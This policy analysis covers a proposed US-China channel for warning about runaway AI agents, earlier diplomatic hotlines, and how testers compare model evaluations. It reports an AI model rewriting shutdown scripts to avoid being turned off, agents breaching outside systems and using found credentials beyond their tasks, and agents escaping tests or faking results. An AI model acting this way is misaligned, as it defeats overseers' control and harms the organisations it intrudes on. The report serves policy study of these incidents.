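The table adds up the hours between the agent's entry into the hospital and CNCERT's acknowledgement. The first two columns take their detection times from the Medicare breach, which took OpenAI 54 days to discover, and from Hugging Face, where about 199 hours passed between the first leak of internal data and the alert of 19 July. The last column assumes the company's monitors work. All three columns give the company the full 24 hours that SB 53 allows to report an imminent danger to life, and assume that it tells CAISI as well as California. The times for CAISI and for approval are assumptions about a well-run channel.

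| Step | Detection as at Medicare | Detection as at Hugging Face | Detection within an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company notices the agent | 1,296 hours | 199 hours | 1 hour |
| Company tells the government | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| CAISI establishes the basic facts | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Official approves the message | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| CNCERT receives and acknowledges it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 1,327 hours (55 days) | 230 hours (almost 10 days) | 32 hours |

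Detection takes up 98% of the time in the Medicare column and 87% in the Hugging Face column, so the warning would reach the hospital hardly any sooner if the diplomats took no time at all. When detection is quick, the company's 24 hours make up three-quarters of the delay. If the company decided that nobody's life was at risk, it could wait 15 days under SB 53, and the last total would rise from 32 to 368 hours. The policy brief proposes that governments notify each other within 48 hours of the incident, a limit only the 32-hour case would meet.

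Better monitoring would therefore improve the channel more than a faster hotline would. OpenAI says its current systems would have caught the Australian breach and paged staff for an urgent review. It has also cut off live internet access in the research environments concerned. If these measures work and other companies adopt them, the next step is to shorten the companies' legal deadline for reporting. Requiring them to call CAISI within two hours of finding an agent in a foreign system would reduce the 32 hours to 10.

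CNCERT can find out more quickly from the hospital. Under China's rules, a report of a serious incident should reach the CAC within about five hours of the hospital noticing it. The channel's first message may therefore be a question from Beijing rather than a warning from Washington. In July, the victim similarly spotted the attack before OpenAI understood that its agents were responsible. TNW also describes a swarm of agents that ran a German wiki for two months before two outside researchers noticed.

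So CAISI and CNCERT need a form for asking whether an intruder belongs to the other side. For example, CNCERT would send CAISI the suspicious addresses and accounts, and CAISI would ask American developers to search their logs for them. This can be very fast. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had saved. Hugging Face had found an OpenAI server name and the same outside account in its own investigation, and the two companies matched their evidence that day. Two governments would be slower, but they could use the same method.

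### When warnings backfire

People who get too many warnings may stop reading them carefully. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' wishes, escaped from tests or faked results. Even if all 44 had involved China, they would add little to the workload of CNCERT, which handled more than 100,000 security incidents in 2022. The officials who approve messages and brief ministers are more likely to tire of them, and a minister who has received several warnings about harmless agents may ignore the next one. Sending immediate notifications only when an agent has actually got in, and putting other incidents in the monthly summary, would reduce this risk.

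A company may also hesitate to warn anyone because it fears the warning will be used as evidence against it. Albanese threatened legal consequences after the Medicare breach, and Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge, told Jose and Thomas that governments should enforce existing laws against computer intrusion before writing new ones about AI. He has a point, since a break-in is still harmful when a program carries it out. The policy brief proposes making reports confidential and non-punitive. The two governments could at least agree not to treat a notification itself as proof of guilt, but they could not stop a Chinese hospital from suing, and they would have trouble justifying any attempt to do so to the public.

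Warnings can also help attackers. In July OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, a program that other companies also use. The agents also found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. A message that described the flaws or listed the credentials would have revealed them to anyone who intercepted it. OpenAI reported flaws to Artifactory's maker. Stolen credentials should likewise be reported to the company that issued them, which can cancel them within minutes. CNCERT needs to know only that this has happened.

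A warning is hardest to handle when the recipient does not believe it. China could take an American message about a runaway agent as a cover story for spying, particularly if the agent had visited a military hospital or a weapons laboratory. China might be right, because an intelligence service that knew about the channel could send in an agent, wait until someone caught it and then report an accident. CNCERT could not rule this out from the message alone, and telling a concealed attack from an honest mistake is largely a matter of verification. But a warning that arrives before the victim has noticed anything is more credible than one that follows a complaint, because a spy would have had good reason to keep quiet. With a delay of 55 days, or even 10, an honest government would seldom warn the victim early enough to gain that credibility.

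## Keeping a channel open during a political crisis

Since 1998 the United States and China have set up several emergency channels, but Chinese officials have mostly declined to use them during emergencies. CNCERT could therefore receive a timely warning from CAISI and leave it unanswered because of a dispute between the two governments over Taiwan. The history of the earlier channels gives some idea of how likely this is and which arrangements might help.

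### The presidents' line and the defence ministers' line

The first channel was a secure telephone link between the two presidents, which their foreign ministers announced in April 1998. President Clinton said the link would make it easier "to confer at a moment's notice", according to the think tank Pacific Forum (2022). A year later American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, killing three Chinese journalists. President Jiang Zemin refused to take Clinton's call for several days and suspended military contacts (Freeman and McFarland, *Seatbelts for Speeders*, 2026).

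In April 2001 an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. Accounts of what followed differ. Freeman and McFarland say that China's Foreign Ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador, while Pacific Forum says China answered no calls for 24 hours. Michael Green, who advised President George W. Bush on Asia, told The Christian Science Monitor (*US-China conundrum*) that Bush tried 12 times to reach Jiang and failed. It isn't clear whether anyone tried the hotline. In all these accounts, the Chinese leadership did not want to talk in the first hours.

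The Defense Telephone Link connects the American defense secretary with China's defense minister. The two sides agreed on it in February 2008, after years of American requests, and added video in 2015. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* reports that one side must ask to talk, the other must agree, and the two must set a time before they can speak, with 48 hours allowed for the response. That is longer than the 32 hours a warning about the hospital would take from start to finish if the company's monitors worked. Jamestown found that the only Chinese military line without this delay connects front-line Chinese and Indian commanders at half a dozen or more points along their disputed border.

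The two militaries regularly use the Defense Telephone Link for routine business, but it has worked badly in emergencies. Nobody seems to have used it in 2016, when a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone. During House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, neither Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin nor General Mark Milley, then the top American officer, could reach his counterpart. In February 2023, Austin tried the line within hours of an American fighter shooting down a Chinese balloon, but the Chinese defense minister, Wei Fenghe, declined to talk, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). Wei's ministry said Washington had not created the right atmosphere.

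The link between the two militaries did work in the autumn of 2020, when Beijing feared that President Trump might provoke a military crisis before the election. Unofficial talks involving people outside government helped pass this concern to the Pentagon, and Milley used the link to assure his Chinese counterpart that Trump would not provoke a crisis.

Freeman and McFarland attribute the difference between 2020 and 2023 to Beijing's fears. In 2020 Chinese leaders thought an American attack might be close and wanted to find out whether it was, but in 2023 they had no such worry. Jamestown goes further and treats Chinese silence as a sign that Beijing sees no immediate danger of escalation. That reading fits the two calls, but relying on it in an AI incident would be reckless, because silence from CNCERT could also mean that nobody senior had understood the message.

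### The maritime talks and the cyber working group

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement provides for meetings between officers to prevent collisions, not for emergency calls. Godek and Elmgren use it as their model. They think such arrangements last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit in practical ways.

Even so, after Pelosi's visit the Chinese Foreign Ministry cancelled the maritime meetings as one of eight countermeasures. The officers did not meet again until April 2024, about 20 months later, after Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to restore military contacts.

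The US-China Cyber Working Group lasted ten months. It first met in July 2013, and both governments recognised it as their main platform for talks on cyber issues, according to the U.S. State Department's *U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue Outcomes of the Strategic Track* (2013). American diplomats ran the group, but it was the US Justice Department that announced charges on 19 May 2014 against five Chinese military officers for stealing trade secrets. China suspended the group at once, citing American "lack of sincerity", according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel* (2014).

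A dialogue on cybercrime replaced it after the two presidents' 2015 agreement on cyber theft, and produced another hotline, run by China's police ministry and the US Justice and Homeland Security departments. The two sides launched the hotline in 2016 and planned to exchange samples of malicious software and attackers' internet addresses, and to tell each other how useful the information had been, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016). These exchanges are close to what an AI desk would do. In October 2017, officials of the first Trump administration and their Chinese counterparts promised to make full use of the line, as Digital Watch's *First US-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue takes place* reported. There seems to be no public evidence that anyone has used it in an emergency.

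### Direct contact between emergency response teams

CNCERT has dealt directly with its American equivalent, US-CERT. In June 2013, while the two governments were accusing each other of hacking, Chinese officials said CNCERT had done its best that year to handle the cases US-CERT raised and had reported back on them. CNCERT's head, Huang Chengqing, thought the most effective approach was to "start from the basic level", with more contact between front-line agencies, according to China Daily (2013). This cooperation did not stop CNCERT from criticising the Americans publicly. At about the same time, it announced that servers in the United States had hijacked 2.91 million Chinese machines in five months.

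In July 2013 the two governments decided that the teams should hold consultations. Two years later the teams still had no joint procedure. The Diplomat (2015) described their contact as ad hoc, with no agreement on how to handle requests or what information one side had to supply before the other would act. CNCERT had gone much further with the Japanese and South Korean teams. The three met every year and had set up a 24-hour technical hotline, even though China and Japan were then in a bitter dispute over islands.

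CNCERT's contact with US-CERT appears to have outlasted the Cyber Working Group. The Diplomat still described it in the present tense more than a year after China suspended the group, and the Carnegie Endowment (2019) listed cooperation between response teams among the existing channels. This is the closest precedent for CAISI and CNCERT, and it is mildly encouraging. However, the contact may have survived because it was too minor to be worth cutting off, and CAISI would have to build its own relationship with CNCERT.

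### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

The US-Soviet, later US-Russian, Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers have a much better record. In 1983 a group led by Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed centres that would watch for nuclear incidents, manage crises and discuss nuclear doctrine. The Soviet side insisted on a narrower role. Under the September 1987 agreement, the State Department and the Soviet Defence Ministry each opened a centre mainly to send the notices that arms control treaties required (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, 2023).

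The American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with Moscow in its first year. Its officers work around the clock, translating incoming messages and passing them to the right agencies. They test the line every two hours, and a person responds at the other end. The centre has two backup sites and connects through both satellites and undersea cables, according to TIME. Governments agree on the format of each notice in advance, so the officers don't need a minister's permission to send one.

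They can also send messages that no treaty covers. On 11 September 2001, when the United States raised its military alert and the Pentagon's link was down, the State Department used the centre to tell Moscow that the alert was not directed at Russia. Nobody can know how Russia would have reacted without the message.

In 1995 Norway notified Russia's Foreign Ministry that it was about to launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the radar crews, and President Boris Yeltsin put his nuclear forces on high alert. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think a notice sent through the Russian centre would have reached the military. They are probably right, because the centre was inside the Defence Ministry, while the Foreign Ministry had to forward the notice to another part of the government. A warning that CNCERT sent up through the CAC, but not to He Lifeng's staff, could similarly fail to reach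 the officials who need it.

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but the American centre still sent 1,182 notices that year and received 891 under New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The notices stopped only after Russia suspended the treaty in 2023. Officials then told TIME that Russian messages would probably fall below a tenth of their 2019 level, but the tests of the channel continued every two hours.

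The line remains open even though most of the treaties it served have ended, including New START, which expired in February 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), Russian officials say they remain committed to giving notice of missile launches and to nuclear crisis communication. A bill in Congress would write the American centre into law.

China has been slower to accept anything similar. It reportedly gave Washington little notice when it tested a submarine-launched missile in July 2026, although it has an agreement with Russia to announce launches. Gottemoeller and Zhukov observe that the Chinese government is not used to routine messages sent without constant oversight from superiors. There was a small change in November, when the American, Russian and Chinese leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks.

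### Testing the design choices

| Channel | Hosts | Routine use | In a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidents' line | Leaders' offices | Little known | No quick contact in 1999 or 2001 |
| Defense Telephone Link | Military | Regular calls | Worked in 2020, refused in 2023 |
| Maritime agreement | Military | Scheduled meetings | Cancelled in 2022, resumed in 2024 |
| Cyber Working Group | Mainly diplomats | Occasional meetings | Suspended in 2014 |
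| CNCERT and US-CERT | Engineers | Occasional requests | Seems to have survived 2014; no known emergency use |
| China-India border lines | Front-line officers | Calls about minor incidents | Immediate calls possible |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | State Department; Russian Defence Ministry | Tests every two hours, treaty notices | Stayed open after 2022 |

The Carnegie Endowment (2021) found that military contacts often suffer first when relations worsen, which supports Elmgren and Koh's preference for civilian hosts. But the Cyber Working Group, a diplomatic forum, lasted less than a year, and five of China's eight countermeasures in 2022 suspended civilian cooperation on matters such as climate change, drugs and crime. A defence ministry hosts the Russian end of the most durable line in the table. A civilian host is still the better choice for AI because civilian engineers would do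 most of the work, but it gives the channel only modest protection.

Routine use has stronger support. Kelly and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit in California, argue that Washington and Beijing need a "habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. The nuclear centres are the best evidence for this view. The Defense Telephone Link suggests that such a habit has limits, because years of ordinary calls did not persuade Wei to take Austin's. Routine use keeps the equipment working and the staff competent, but it can't give a Chinese official permission to speak.

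Regular tests would also help CAISI interpret a missing reply during a crisis. If CNCERT answered the morning test but not a warning, CAISI would know that the line worked and that someone in Beijing had probably decided not to reply. If the test also failed, the fault might be technical.

An AI channel would have trouble building this habit because no treaty would require the two sides to exchange messages. The American nuclear centre has also handled notices about cyber incidents since 2013, but between 2017 and 2022 it exchanged only 26 of them with all its partners, compared with nearly 12,900 notices under New START. CAISI and CNCERT would have to generate regular messages themselves, through a daily test that a person answers and the monthly summary of near misses.

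Having engineers at each end of the channel is useful only if they are allowed to communicate. According to Freeman and McFarland, lower-ranking Chinese officials who deal directly with a foreign government risk accusations of foreign influence, so they wait until the leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. A written hotline would help. Freeman and McFarland cite a proposal by Christian Ruhl, who studies global risks, for one on which the recipient can acknowledge a message without formally replying. A CNCERT engineer could then confirm receipt without committing China to anything. The CAC would have to approve this in advance, preferably in writing, since an engineer is unlikely to rely on a spoken assurance during a crisis.

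Backing from the two leaders has helped to open channels and, in 2023, to restore some, but it has not kept them open. The presidents' own line did no better than the others, and cutting off a channel that presidents have announced is a more visible protest. Freeman and McFarland therefore favour low-profile contacts, while Elmgren and Koh want formal recognition so that both governments keep paying for the channel. The two aims are compatible if the presidents publicly sponsor the AI Dialogue and keep the technical desks as low-profile as possible. Beijing could then suspend the Dialogue in protest while the desks continued to exchange test messages.

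Keeping the channel open requires separating the desks from other disputes, which will be difficult for CAISI. In 2014, the charges that offended Beijing at least came from a different department than the one running the working group. CAISI is part of Commerce, which administers the export controls that Beijing most resents. If Commerce blacklisted another Chinese laboratory, CAISI could not plausibly claim that its own department was uninvolved. This is another reason for the State Department to lead the American side. CNCERT has the same problem when it publishes accusations against American intelligence agencies.

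### Whether Beijing would spare a technical channel

Rush Doshi, who handled China policy in Biden's National Security Council, said in Mint's *US and China pursue guardrails to stop AI rivalry* that the fundamental question was whether the Chinese would use a hotline, "which historically they haven't done". Freeman and McFarland give several reasons for this. Chinese strategists often see a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage, which a quick reassuring call would waste. Beijing also worries that hotlines are "seatbelts for speeders" that would encourage American forces to take more risks near China's coast. It might likewise worry that American AI companies will be less careful to avoid accidents if they can explain them within hours. On this view, China treats a channel as a favour to withdraw when relations worsen, whether military officers or engineers run it.

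The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is an uncomfortable precedent for the hospital case, which would begin in much the same way. The United States bombed the embassy by mistake, hurting people inside, and the American president could not get through to China's leader to explain.

When Clinton called Jiang, the damage in Belgrade was already done, and he could offer little beyond regret. CAISI, by contrast, would be offering information that could stop an agent while it was still moving through the hospital's network. Beijing would have a selfish reason to read the message, just as it had one for taking Milley's call in 2020. CAISI should therefore send the addresses and the means of stopping the agent first, and diplomats should handle any apologies.

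Elmgren and Koh hope that shared exposure could protect the channel. They argue that neither government can easily use it to extract concessions if both think they benefit about equally. The argument has limits, since climate change threatens both countries and China still suspended talks on it. But missing a warning about an intruder might do immediate harm, unlike missing a few months of climate talks. China also suspended cooperation on drugs, which did China little harm because Americans were the ones dying of fentanyl. The best-known AI escapes of 2026 began at an American company, so for now China would probably have more to lose than the United States from cutting off the warnings.

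The argument that a channel would survive a crisis because it connects low-ranking officials is weaker. The contacts between computer emergency response teams and the hotlines on the China-India border suggest that working-level channels can survive bad relations. But China has also left calls from the Philippines unanswered on a working-level maritime hotline. Low rank may keep a channel from attracting attention, but it won't protect the channel if Beijing decides to use it to send a political signal.

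Washington could close the channel too. In 2023 it called off Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing over the Chinese balloon. Since 2011 Congress has barred NASA, a civilian technical agency like CAISI, from most direct cooperation with China, and it could do the same to CAISI after one embarrassing leak.

There are few cases to judge from. The US-China record has about half a dozen emergencies over 25 years, with one clear success. Most of what is known about them comes from Americans, and calls that went smoothly may never have become public. The cases differ in so many ways that nobody can say whether a different host or more routine use would have changed the result, and none tested a civilian technical channel in an emergency. They can't be used to estimate how likely CNCERT would be to answer, but they are enough to make it unwise for CAISI to rely on a reply.

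CAISI should send its warning anyway and keep sending updates, since CNCERT may be reading them. The American company should shut down whatever it can on its end without waiting for China. CISA could write to CNCERT separately, as one response team to another. If that also failed, the Americans could ask Japan's or South Korea's team to pass the addresses to CNCERT over their own technical hotline, assuming it still works. That would spare Beijing from taking an American call.

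## Comparing methods for testing AI models

Bessent expects the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release. That could mean anything from agreeing on a glossary to letting Chinese engineers try an unreleased American model. MacCarthy and Schonander argue for a modest exchange in which each side explains its testing protocols without asking for a concession in return. They would keep access to American models off the agenda.

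| Kind of exchange | Example | What a government gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | An agreed meaning for "loss of control" | Almost nothing |
| Published test methods | Guidance on how to run and score a test | Nothing that is still secret |
| Parallel tests of one open-weight model | Both sides run the same tasks on a DeepSeek model | Some of its testing skill |
| Results | Scores from tests the other side has not seen | What it worries about and, for its own models, what they can do |
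| Access to unreleased models | Chinese testers try an American prototype | Possibly a way to copy the model |

CAISI would compare testing methods mostly with the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, but CNCERT could advise on whether a hacking test resembles a real intrusion.

### What counts as a safe model

The two countries also need to clarify their terms. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and Chinese testers often include political content under it. In a test with the company Ant Group, CAICT found that 6% of the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model involved sensitive categories and called this a "new type of content security risk", according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026).

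CAISI treats censorship as a fault in a model. In its test of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, CAISI found that the model's answers matched about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. A model that gave uncensored answers about a subject banned in China could therefore do well on CAISI's test and badly on a Chinese one.

The two sides could leave political speech out of the talks, but they would still have to define terms such as "loss of control", which could mean an agent ignoring an instruction or copying itself onto other machines.

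### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

In autumn 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The American models did better on almost all of them and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. MeriTalk reported that Lutnick described CAISI's report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". The report also called the Chinese models a risk to US national security, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025).

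CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking that November. It was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but it solved 40% of the 40 hacking exercises in Cybench, no more than an older DeepSeek model. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5%.

The most detailed of these evaluations covers DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that CAISI ran on its own cloud servers in April 2026. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in five fields and combined the scores with a method from school testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* depends only on the gap between the model's ability, θᵢ, and the task's difficulty, δⱼ:

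pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability. CAISI estimated the models' abilities from all the results at once and converted the estimates into points like those used in chess ratings. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times as high. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.

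By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro performs roughly as well as American models only two months old. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On one set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. The gap was wider on PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, where V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI says it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which is a good answer to the charge that it picked the ones that favoured American models. But tests chosen in advance can still favour one side, and DeepSeek cannot inspect PortBench.

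Beijing does not seem to have officially disputed these scores. The clearest public criticism came from the German news site The Decoder. Its article *China is falling behind in the AI race* remarked that CAISI probably had a political agenda, and contrasted the widening gap CAISI reported with an independent index on which the gap had stayed about the same. CAISI's closest partner, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also gets somewhat different numbers. It estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, so the two estimates measure different things.

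UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76%. K3 never gained full control of the target, the most severe outcome, which the American models achieved on about 20 of the 41 tasks.

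The institutes also tested K3 in a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, though nobody was defending the network. The institutes could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

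In these reports, CAISI mainly measures how far ahead the US is. That is reasonable given its mandate, but it would be a poor basis for talks about risk, because a model that is eight months behind can still be good enough to hack into a hospital's computers.

### What Chinese testers have done

The Shanghai AI Laboratory assesses how close a model is to being dangerous. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covered 18 models, nine American and eight Chinese, in seven areas of risk. It set a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" at an intolerable level of risk. A developer could release a model in the green zone as usual, would need stronger safeguards in the yellow zone, and should suspend work in the red zone.

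None of the 18 models crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking. Most reached the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and the laboratory could not rule out that most were also in that zone for biological and chemical risks. A February 2026 update, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), added harder hacking scenarios but covered only five areas, excluding biology and chemistry.

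The laboratory tested general ability with OpenCompass, a Chinese program, and Inspect, UK AISI's free software for running tests and recording what a model does. In *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) took this as a sign that Chinese methods were moving closer to British and American ones, although they judged China's work on evaluation to be much less mature. CAISI also used Inspect to test DeepSeek V4 Pro, so engineers in Shanghai and Washington could already exchange a test as a file that both can run.

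CAICT's tests are closer to product certification. In 2026 it invited Chinese companies to register their models for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publish results. The tests covered five categories, including the safety of coding models and of AI smartphones. The previous year, CAICT tested 15 coding models and rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. It anonymised most of its results, which limits what CAISI could learn from them.

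Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which appeared in November, is the closest thing to a Chinese check on CAISI's work. It tested a newer version of V4 Pro for hacking, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek paid for the assessment, but Concordia says the company had no say over the findings. The model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas, which broadly agrees with CAISI's view of the earlier version.

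Concordia also found that, without added guardrails, DeepSeek's model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being turned off in 40% of the relevant cases, compared with 12% when guardrails were added. Concordia warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so neither figure reliably predicts what it would do elsewhere.

The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of 857 model releases by nine Chinese companies, and only nine releases had results available by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies may well have run private tests, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable American figure. Still, a company can't take back a model's weights once it publishes them, so exchanging testing methods would do the most good if it led Chinese developers to test more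 before release.

### What allied testers learned from each other

The best evidence on how much testers differ comes from institutes that had no reason to mislead one another. Ten governments and blocs, including the United States but not China, belong to a network of AI institutes now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network published its first best-practice guide in July, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

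In the first exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on the same school mathematics problems. The model scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British test and 89.9% in the Singaporean test. Engineers from the three institutes shared their code and output logs, and found that they had set different limits on the length of answers and used different software to extract the final answer from the model's text. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2% (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

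On a reading test, each of the three teams deliberately wrote its own instructions for the model. The model scored 73.3% with the British team, 77.5% with the Singaporean team and 82.7% with the American team, which had spent extra time improving its instructions. All three scores are correct, but the American score is closer to the best the model can do, while the British score is closer to what it does with little help.

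If CAISI and CAICT had obtained scores of 96% and 90% on the mathematics test without exchanging logs, each might have suspected the other of cheating. Engineers from allied countries met weekly to resolve a gap of that size, even though the test contained nothing secret.

*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Government, 2025) describes a second exercise, which looked at how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third, which Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, gave agents tasks involving fraud, leaked personal information and hacking. The United States took no part in either exercise, but the testers in the third used Cybench code that CAISI had put online. Chinese testers could use the same code without meeting US officials.

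Tests of AI agents had additional sources of error. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* found that the two AI models judging the fraud and privacy tests disagreed with human graders about 23% and 28% of the time, usually by being too lenient. In the hacking tests, the agents ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so some scores may be too low. Raising the randomness of the answers made one model worse and hardly affected the other. A Chinese and an American institute could easily disagree for any of these reasons.

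### When a gap is only noise

Chance can also produce a gap. Suppose CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory each run 200 independent hacking tasks on one open-weight model. The model completes 62% of CAISI's tasks and 54% of the laboratory's. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.54 × 0.46 / 200) ≈ 0.049

or about 4.9 percentage points. Statisticians usually want a gap of about twice the standard error before they take it seriously, and 8 points is only 1.6 times. Even if the model were equally good at both sets of tasks, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. The two institutes have no disagreement to explain yet.

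With 800 tasks each, the standard error falls to about 2.5 points. The same 8-point gap is then more than three times the standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in a thousand tries. But quadrupling the number of tasks only halves the standard error, and good hacking tasks take a lot of work to write. With 40 tasks each, the number in Cybench, the standard error would be 11 points.

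Using the same tasks is cheaper. When each institute writes its own, one set may simply be harder. Suppose instead that both run the same 200 tasks and compare them one by one. The model succeeds for both institutes on 100 tasks, only for CAISI on 24, only for the laboratory on 8, and for neither on 68. The totals are still 62% and 54%, but the 168 tasks on which the institutes agree no longer add noise. The standard error is now

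√(24 + 8 − (24 − 8)² / 200) / 200 ≈ 0.028

or about 2.8 points, nearly as good as 800 separate tasks each. The engineers also get a list of 32 tasks to look at, and by reading the logs they can often find out what differed.

The two institutes could agree about how a model performs on 200 shared tasks and still be wrong about how it would handle others. NIST guidance published in February distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider range of similar questions (Jamison, 2026, *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*).

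The institutes should also use the same settings, because statistics can show that a gap in scores is probably real but can't explain it. Singapore's mathematics score was six points lower partly because of how its software read the answers. Asking more questions would have made that score more precise without correcting it. Before testing, the institutes would need to agree on the exact version of the model, its tools, the length and randomness of its answers, the scoring rule, and whether any safeguards are switched on. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), CAISI's draft guidance on benchmarks recommends that testers first write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result.

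A first US-Chinese trial could use one Chinese and one American open-weight model and a few hundred harmless programming tasks. If the two institutes couldn't get matching scores on those, there would be little point in comparing their results on pathogens.

### Tests that are dangerous to share

A good test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen has to include the important questions, such as why a particular laboratory step fails and how to fix it. Together, the test and its answers form part of a manual for making the pathogen. Similarly, a private hacking test reveals which weaknesses its developers think are worth attacking.

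Results can be sensitive as well. If CAISI told Beijing that an unreleased American model had passed a difficult hacking test, Chinese officials would learn what American spies might soon be able to do. If CAISI instead reported that the model had failed, and the model later broke into a similar system, they would learn what the test could not detect.

Sharing test questions can also make the results unreliable, which is why Scale AI keeps the DualChem questions private. If the questions got into a Chinese developer's training data, even by accident, CAISI could no longer trust that developer's scores on them. Chinese testers would have the same problem if their questions reached an American developer.

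Much of the rest is safe to share. The institutes could tell each other which subjects a test covers, how many tasks it has, how experts checked them, how the scoring works and how large the uncertainty is. Some testers already publish this kind of information. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, for instance, gives results and methods for tests on chemical and biological misuse but keeps the questions private. The two institutes could check that they grade alike by both grading answers about a harmless laboratory procedure, such as growing yeast.

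Tests of hacking ability should use publicly known software flaws, as ExploitBench does. Testing models on current software could turn up new flaws, and China's rules would generally forbid the Shanghai laboratory from giving the unpublished details to CAISI. Z.ai used to keep a public list of flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found. It has since taken the list down and says it will publish future findings through state databases, according to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*.

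### The dispute over access

The two countries disagree most about access to the models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software, and let selected organisations use it to protect their systems. The group grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, but none of the organisations were Chinese. A Chinese think tank asked for access, and Amodei refused.

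The Chinese side argues that nobody can properly assess a model without access to it. This is a fair point, and access is currently unequal. CAISI can download most leading Chinese models and run them on its own machines, and it can test American models with their safeguards off. Chinese testers can use only the public versions of closed American models, if they can get access at all. The Shanghai laboratory tested five closed American models in 2025, and Concordia included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its assessment, but neither could have tested Mythos. Yet Chinese hospitals and banks use some of the same software as American ones, so the flaws that Mythos finds could endanger them as well.

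Many in Washington see a request for access as a request for technology. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. It was referring mainly to distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. MacCarthy and Schonander noted that Triolo called Chinese access to the latest American models, even for defending computers, "politically radioactive".

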